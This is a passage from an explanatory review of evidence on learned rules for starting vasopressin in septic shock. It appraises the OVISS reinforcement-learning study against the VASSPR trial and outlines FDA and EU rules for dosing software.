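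Doctors also depart from rules simpler than a learned policy. De Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, studied 155 patients at one hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 micrograms per kg per minute (µg/kg/min) and not before. Doctors followed it in 98 patients, or 63%. Judging from the reported percentages, they started the drug too early in 19 of the other 57 patients and withheld it in 38 despite a high enough norepinephrine dose. A learned rule that weighs a dozen measurements would be harder to check than this single threshold, and doctors might follow it less often, or follow it without checking.

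The Cleveland Clinic has designed a pilot trial called CASPER-Pilot. *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a plan to enrol 300 adults in a medical intensive care unit, where decision support in the electronic record randomises patients to early or standard vasopressin. According to MedPath's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the main aim is to find out whether prompts can produce two groups that start the drug at different norepinephrine doses. The investigators will also measure how often vasopressin is started within the assigned dose range. If the starting points don't differ, a larger trial would compare two groups that received much the same care. The same system could later deliver a learned rule.

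### How large a trial would need to be

Deferral makes a policy easier to evaluate on past records but harder to test in a trial. Suppose a policy changes treatment for one patient in five and lowers the death rate of those patients from 25% to 20%. The other four in five receive the care they would have had anyway, so the death rate across all patients falls only from 25% to 24%.

| Who enters the trial | Death rate with usual care | Death rate with the policy | Patients needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference |
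|---|---|---|---|
| Every patient | 25% | 24% | About 58,000 |
| Only patients for whom the policy and the doctor disagree | 25% | 20% | About 2,200 |

In the second design, the doctor records a plan, the software compares it with the policy's choice, and the patient joins the trial only if the two differ. Researchers would have to monitor about 11,000 patients to find 2,200 such cases. They would first need a silent run, in which doctors don't see the policy's choices, to learn how often the two differ.

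A weakness of this design is that doctors learn from the advice. A doctor who has seen the software recommend early vasopressin for three patients may give it to a fourth in the usual-care group. Investigators can avoid much of this by randomising whole hospitals. In a cluster-crossover trial, each hospital uses one strategy for a period and then switches to the other, so it serves as its own comparison.

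### A learned rule for starting vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2025), the report of the OVISS study, presents a learned rule for when to add vasopressin in patients already receiving norepinephrine. The study covers 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals, but the rule was learned from only 3,608 of them, treated at five California hospitals between 2012 and 2023. Another 628 patients from those hospitals were used for internal validation. The remaining 10,217 came from three outside datasets: MIMIC-IV, the multi-hospital database eICU, and the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. OVISS is one of the few studies to test a policy learned elsewhere on MIMIC-IV's Boston patients.

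The team divided each stay into hourly steps, up to 120 hours from the start of shock. In each hour the algorithm chose whether to start vasopressin or not, and it did not choose a dose. In the three outside datasets, the results were:

| | MIMIC-IV | eICU | Pittsburgh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3,056 | 910 | 6,251 |
| Clinicians started vasopressin | 1,485 (49%) | 179 (20%) | 1,522 (24%) |
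| The rule would have started it | 2,649 (87%) | 813 (89%) | 5,422 (87%) |
| Median norepinephrine dose at start, clinicians (µg/kg/min) | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Median norepinephrine dose at start, rule | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Median hours from onset of shock, clinicians | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Median hours from onset of shock, rule | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Across all three, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, compared with 31% in practice. It would have done so at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 µg/kg/min, compared with 0.37 in practice. The 0.37 comes from the 3,186 patients whom doctors chose to treat, and the 0.20 comes from 8,884 patients, many of them less ill, so part of the gap comes from treating more patients rather than treating the same patients sooner. In the Boston data, the rule's median start was an hour later than the clinicians'.

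Doctors and the rule usually differed on when to give vasopressin. Of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended the drug and doctors also gave it, only 338 (14%) received it in the recommended hour.

Using weighted importance sampling, Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated the rule's value to be 31 points higher than that of the clinicians' care (95% interval 15 to 52). They also compared hours in which the doctor's action matched the rule with hours in which it did not, adjusting for recorded differences between patients. Matching the rule was associated with lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

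### How the reward favours vasopressin

*OVISS*, an appraisal on the site The Bottom Line, lists the rewards. A death lost 20 points. Each hour of survival earned 1 point, as did a fall in lactate, a rise in MAP to at least 65 mmHg and a cut in the norepinephrine dose. A fall in the SOFA score, which adds up ratings of failure in six organ systems, earned 3 points.

These rewards can favour vasopressin even if it doesn't improve survival. In the standard SOFA score, a patient on more than 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine gets 4 points for circulation and a patient on 0.1 or less gets 3, while vasopressin doesn't count. Suppose a woman has a MAP of 63 mmHg on 0.12 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. Her doctor adds vasopressin, and four hours later her MAP is 66 on 0.09. The reward for those four hours includes 1 point for blood pressure, 1 for the lower norepinephrine dose and 3 for the lower SOFA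 score. Together they offset a quarter of the penalty for a death, although the only clear changes are the mix of drugs and a 3 mmHg rise in pressure.

The Bottom Line raises other objections to the reward. If only survival time and death are counted, a patient who leaves for an ordinary ward after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies after 44 hours. Rewards that look four to six hours ahead also count some benefits twice, since a Q-value already adds up future rewards.

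The Bottom Line identifies the learning method as fitted Q-iteration, which can choose actions that doctors rarely or never took in a given state, without penalty. This is a risk even with only two possible actions. Doctors started vasopressin in just 908 of the 3,608 California patients, once each, so the estimated value of starting is based on at most 908 cases spread over every degree of illness. Those cases are likely to be fewest for early starts in mildly ill patients, which the rule often recommends.

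### How much the mortality result can bear

The result depends heavily on the analysis settings. When Kalimouttou and colleagues lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 per hour, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and its interval (0.79 to 1.11) included 1, meaning no effect. The association also lost statistical significance when they used two-hour steps or gave the parts of the reward equal weight. A real benefit from vasopressin should not depend on whether the analysis uses one-hour or two-hour steps, though coarser steps could hide a true effect.

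The team calculated an E-value of 1.46. An unrecorded factor that raised both the chance of care matching the rule and the risk of death by 46% could explain the whole association. By the same formula, an increase of about 27% in both would be enough to move the upper end of the interval to no effect. Intensive care doctors act on many unrecorded signs that could plausibly be that strong, such as heart ultrasound results or how well the source of infection is draining.

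Kalimouttou and colleagues ran two further checks for hidden bias, expecting to find no association in either, and found none. They first tested whether agreement with the rule predicted death in odd-numbered as opposed to even-numbered hours. This check is weak because sicker patients are no more likely to die in odd hours than in even ones, so it would find no association even if confounding were severe. They also tested a policy of starting vasopressin in everyone two hours after the onset of shock. The odds ratio was 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30), which does not support the idea that early vasopressin helps all patients.

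Patients whose care matched the learned policy had less than half the odds of needing dialysis (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.46 to 0.49). The Bottom Line notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin did not find much improvement in kidney function. Such a large and precise association therefore probably reflects differences between patients rather than a benefit of the policy.

Agreement with a protocol can predict survival for reasons other than the protocol's benefit, as at de Nadal's hospital. Of the patients whose care followed the 0.25 threshold, 30.6% died, compared with 52.6% of the others. After adjustment for severity and several other factors, departing from the protocol was still associated with 2.27 times the odds of death (1.08 to 4.85). But about 63 of the 98 patients whose care followed the protocol appear never to have reached the norepinephrine dose at which it applied.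 They counted as following it because they were not sick enough to need a decision. Of the 57 others, 38 had reached that dose without receiving vasopressin. Adjustment removes only the part of this difference in severity that the recorded scores capture, and de Nadal accepts that the study can't establish cause.

The norepinephrine dose at which doctors add vasopressin may be mainly a sign of how ill the patient is. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, from the Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM), describes an observational study by Sacha and colleagues in which patients on a higher dose when vasopressin was added had higher mortality, while time since the onset of shock was not associated with mortality after adjustment for severity. Either early vasopressin protects patients before their dose climbs, or patients whose dose climbs are more likely to die whatever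 doctors add. Only a trial that randomly assigns the dose threshold can distinguish between these explanations.

### Thirteen hospitals and two thresholds

Intermountain Health, a hospital group in the western United States, ran such a trial, called VASSPR. *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registry entry, describes a cluster-crossover design in which hospitals alternated between two recommendations. One was to add vasopressin once the combined dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, and the other was to wait until it reached 0.4 µg/kg/min. The vasopressin dose was fixed at 1.8 units an hour (0.03 units a minute). Doctors could depart from the recommendation when they thought it right.

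The registry lists no exclusion criteria. Any adult receiving vasopressors for septic shock at a participating hospital was included, whereas in ARISE FLUIDS doctors left out about half of the eligible patients.

The investigators published their results in *JAMA* in October. Europa Press (2026), in *administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia*, reports that the trial enrolled 3,959 adults at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho between February 2024 and July 2025, almost twice the 2,050 planned in the registry. Over 28 days, the investigators found no significant difference between the groups, with similar survival, length of hospital stay and measures of recovery. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with the lower threshold, but the investigators found no significant effect on how patients fared. Deutsches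 Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) also reports no improvement in mortality or other outcomes.

Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, told Europa Press that it is safe to wait and see whether a patient gets worse before starting an expensive infusion that may not be needed.

### Which claims VASSPR weakens

VASSPR contradicts the simplest reading of OVISS, that starting vasopressin earlier saves lives in septic shock generally. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* quotes the critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah, who said that OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning decides better than clinicians, but does show that outcomes are better when vasopressin starts at much lower norepinephrine doses. Her first point still holds. On her second point, VASSPR is stronger evidence than OVISS, because it was a trial of almost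 4,000 patients, while OVISS found an association in patient records with an E-value of 1.46.

VASSPR could have missed a small benefit. With 3,959 patients in two equal groups and a death rate of around 30%, its margin of error would be about three percentage points either way, and somewhat wider because it randomised hospitals rather than individuals. About 41% of the outside patients in OVISS died in hospital. If the odds ratio of 0.81 applied to the whole stay, matching the rule would cut that to about 36%. VASSPR would probably have detected a five-point drop if the lower threshold had produced it in every patient.

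But the two thresholds lead to different care for only some patients. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 300 might never need as much as 0.1 µg/kg/min, 400 might peak between 0.1 and 0.4, and 300 might go above 0.4. The first 300 would receive no vasopressin under either threshold, and the last 300 would receive it under both, though perhaps starting a few hours apart. If the drug cut deaths by five percentage points among the middle 400 and made no difference to the rest, death rates under the two thresholds would differ by two points overall. If doctors followed the recommendation only 63% of the time, as at de Nadal's hospital, the difference would shrink to about 1.3 points. VASSPR could easily miss a benefit of that size.

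The trial did not test the learned rule. Both of its strategies depend only on the vasopressor dose, while the OVISS rule also uses the time since the onset of shock, the SOFA score, lactate and other measurements. A quarter of the rule's recommendations came at norepinephrine doses below 0.08 µg/kg/min and another quarter came above 0.45, so about half fall outside the range between VASSPR's two thresholds. This comparison is rough because VASSPR counted other vasopressors as well as norepinephrine. If the rule is good at finding the patients who benefit, it could work even if a fixed threshold does not. Kalimouttou and colleagues compared their rule with three simple ones, such as starting when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L. Care that matched the simple rules was associated with higher mortality than the clinicians' actual decisions.

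This defence is limited because a rule that treats 87% of patients isn't very selective. The rule differs from ordinary practice mainly by giving vasopressin to more patients and at lower norepinephrine doses, and the lower threshold in VASSPR moved care in the same direction. A large average benefit from the OVISS rule now looks unlikely. A modest benefit from better choices about whom to treat and when is still possible, but testing for it would take a trial with the learned rule as one of the strategies.

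Such a trial would be feasible. Intermountain is already using the VASSPR infrastructure for further trials within routine care, according to Europa Press. A hospital group with a shared record system could add a learned rule as a third strategy alongside the two thresholds. The Bottom Line supports a real-world test with a human checking each decision, but recommends first updating the algorithm with newer offline methods. The rule's narrow scope could complicate the test, since a doctor who starts vasopressin will also adjust norepinephrine and fluids, which the rule does not cover.

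VASSPR is only indirect evidence about hypotension policies learned from MIMIC-IV. The Decision Points policy, for example, has no separate action for vasopressin. But the trial shows that a treatment strategy can look better in several large databases and then make no detectable difference when hospitals adopt something close to it.

### Rules for software that recommends doses

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that guides treatment as a medical device, but the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some decision support for health professionals. To qualify, the software must work from medical information about the patient and must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a continuous pressure trace. It must support a professional's decision and let them review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the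 software. The FDA's guidance on the exemption counts urgency against a product, because a doctor treating a patient in shock may have no time for that review. A neural network that returns a dose every hour would probably fail the review requirement. Decision Points RL has a better case, since it could list the similar past patients behind a recommendation, but a doctor treating a patient with a MAP of 50 has little time to read the list. Software outside the exemption generally needs FDA authorisation before a company can sell it, and a trial that poses a significant risk to patients also needs the agency's approval.

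In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation places software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa by default. The software moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and to class III, the strictest, if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A wrong vasopressor dose in shock can kill, so class III seems to apply. Devices in all three classes need an assessment by an independent body, and the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI in such devices as high-risk. Developers' duties then include risk management, checks on training data, automatic logs and a design that lets people oversee the system and avoid relying on it too much. These duties take effect later for medical devices than most of the Act's other rules, and the European Commission proposed changes to both laws in late 2025, so developers need to check the text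 in force. Hospitals that build software for their own patients are exempt from part of the device regulation under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs.
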